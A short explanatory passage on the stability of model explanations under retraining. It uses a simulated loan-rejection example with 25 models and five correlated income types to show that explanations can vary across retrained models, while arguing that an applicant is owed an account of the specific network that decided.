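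Whether an explanation survives retraining matters more when someone draws a conclusion about the world, such as which measurement best predicts a disease, because an answer that depends on the random seed is not a finding about the disease. It also matters to people affected by a decision. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. An applicant might object that the choice between these reasons was arbitrary, even if each was true of its own model. But an applicant who asks why the lender's network refused the loan needs an explanation of that network, since the other 24 took no part in the decision.
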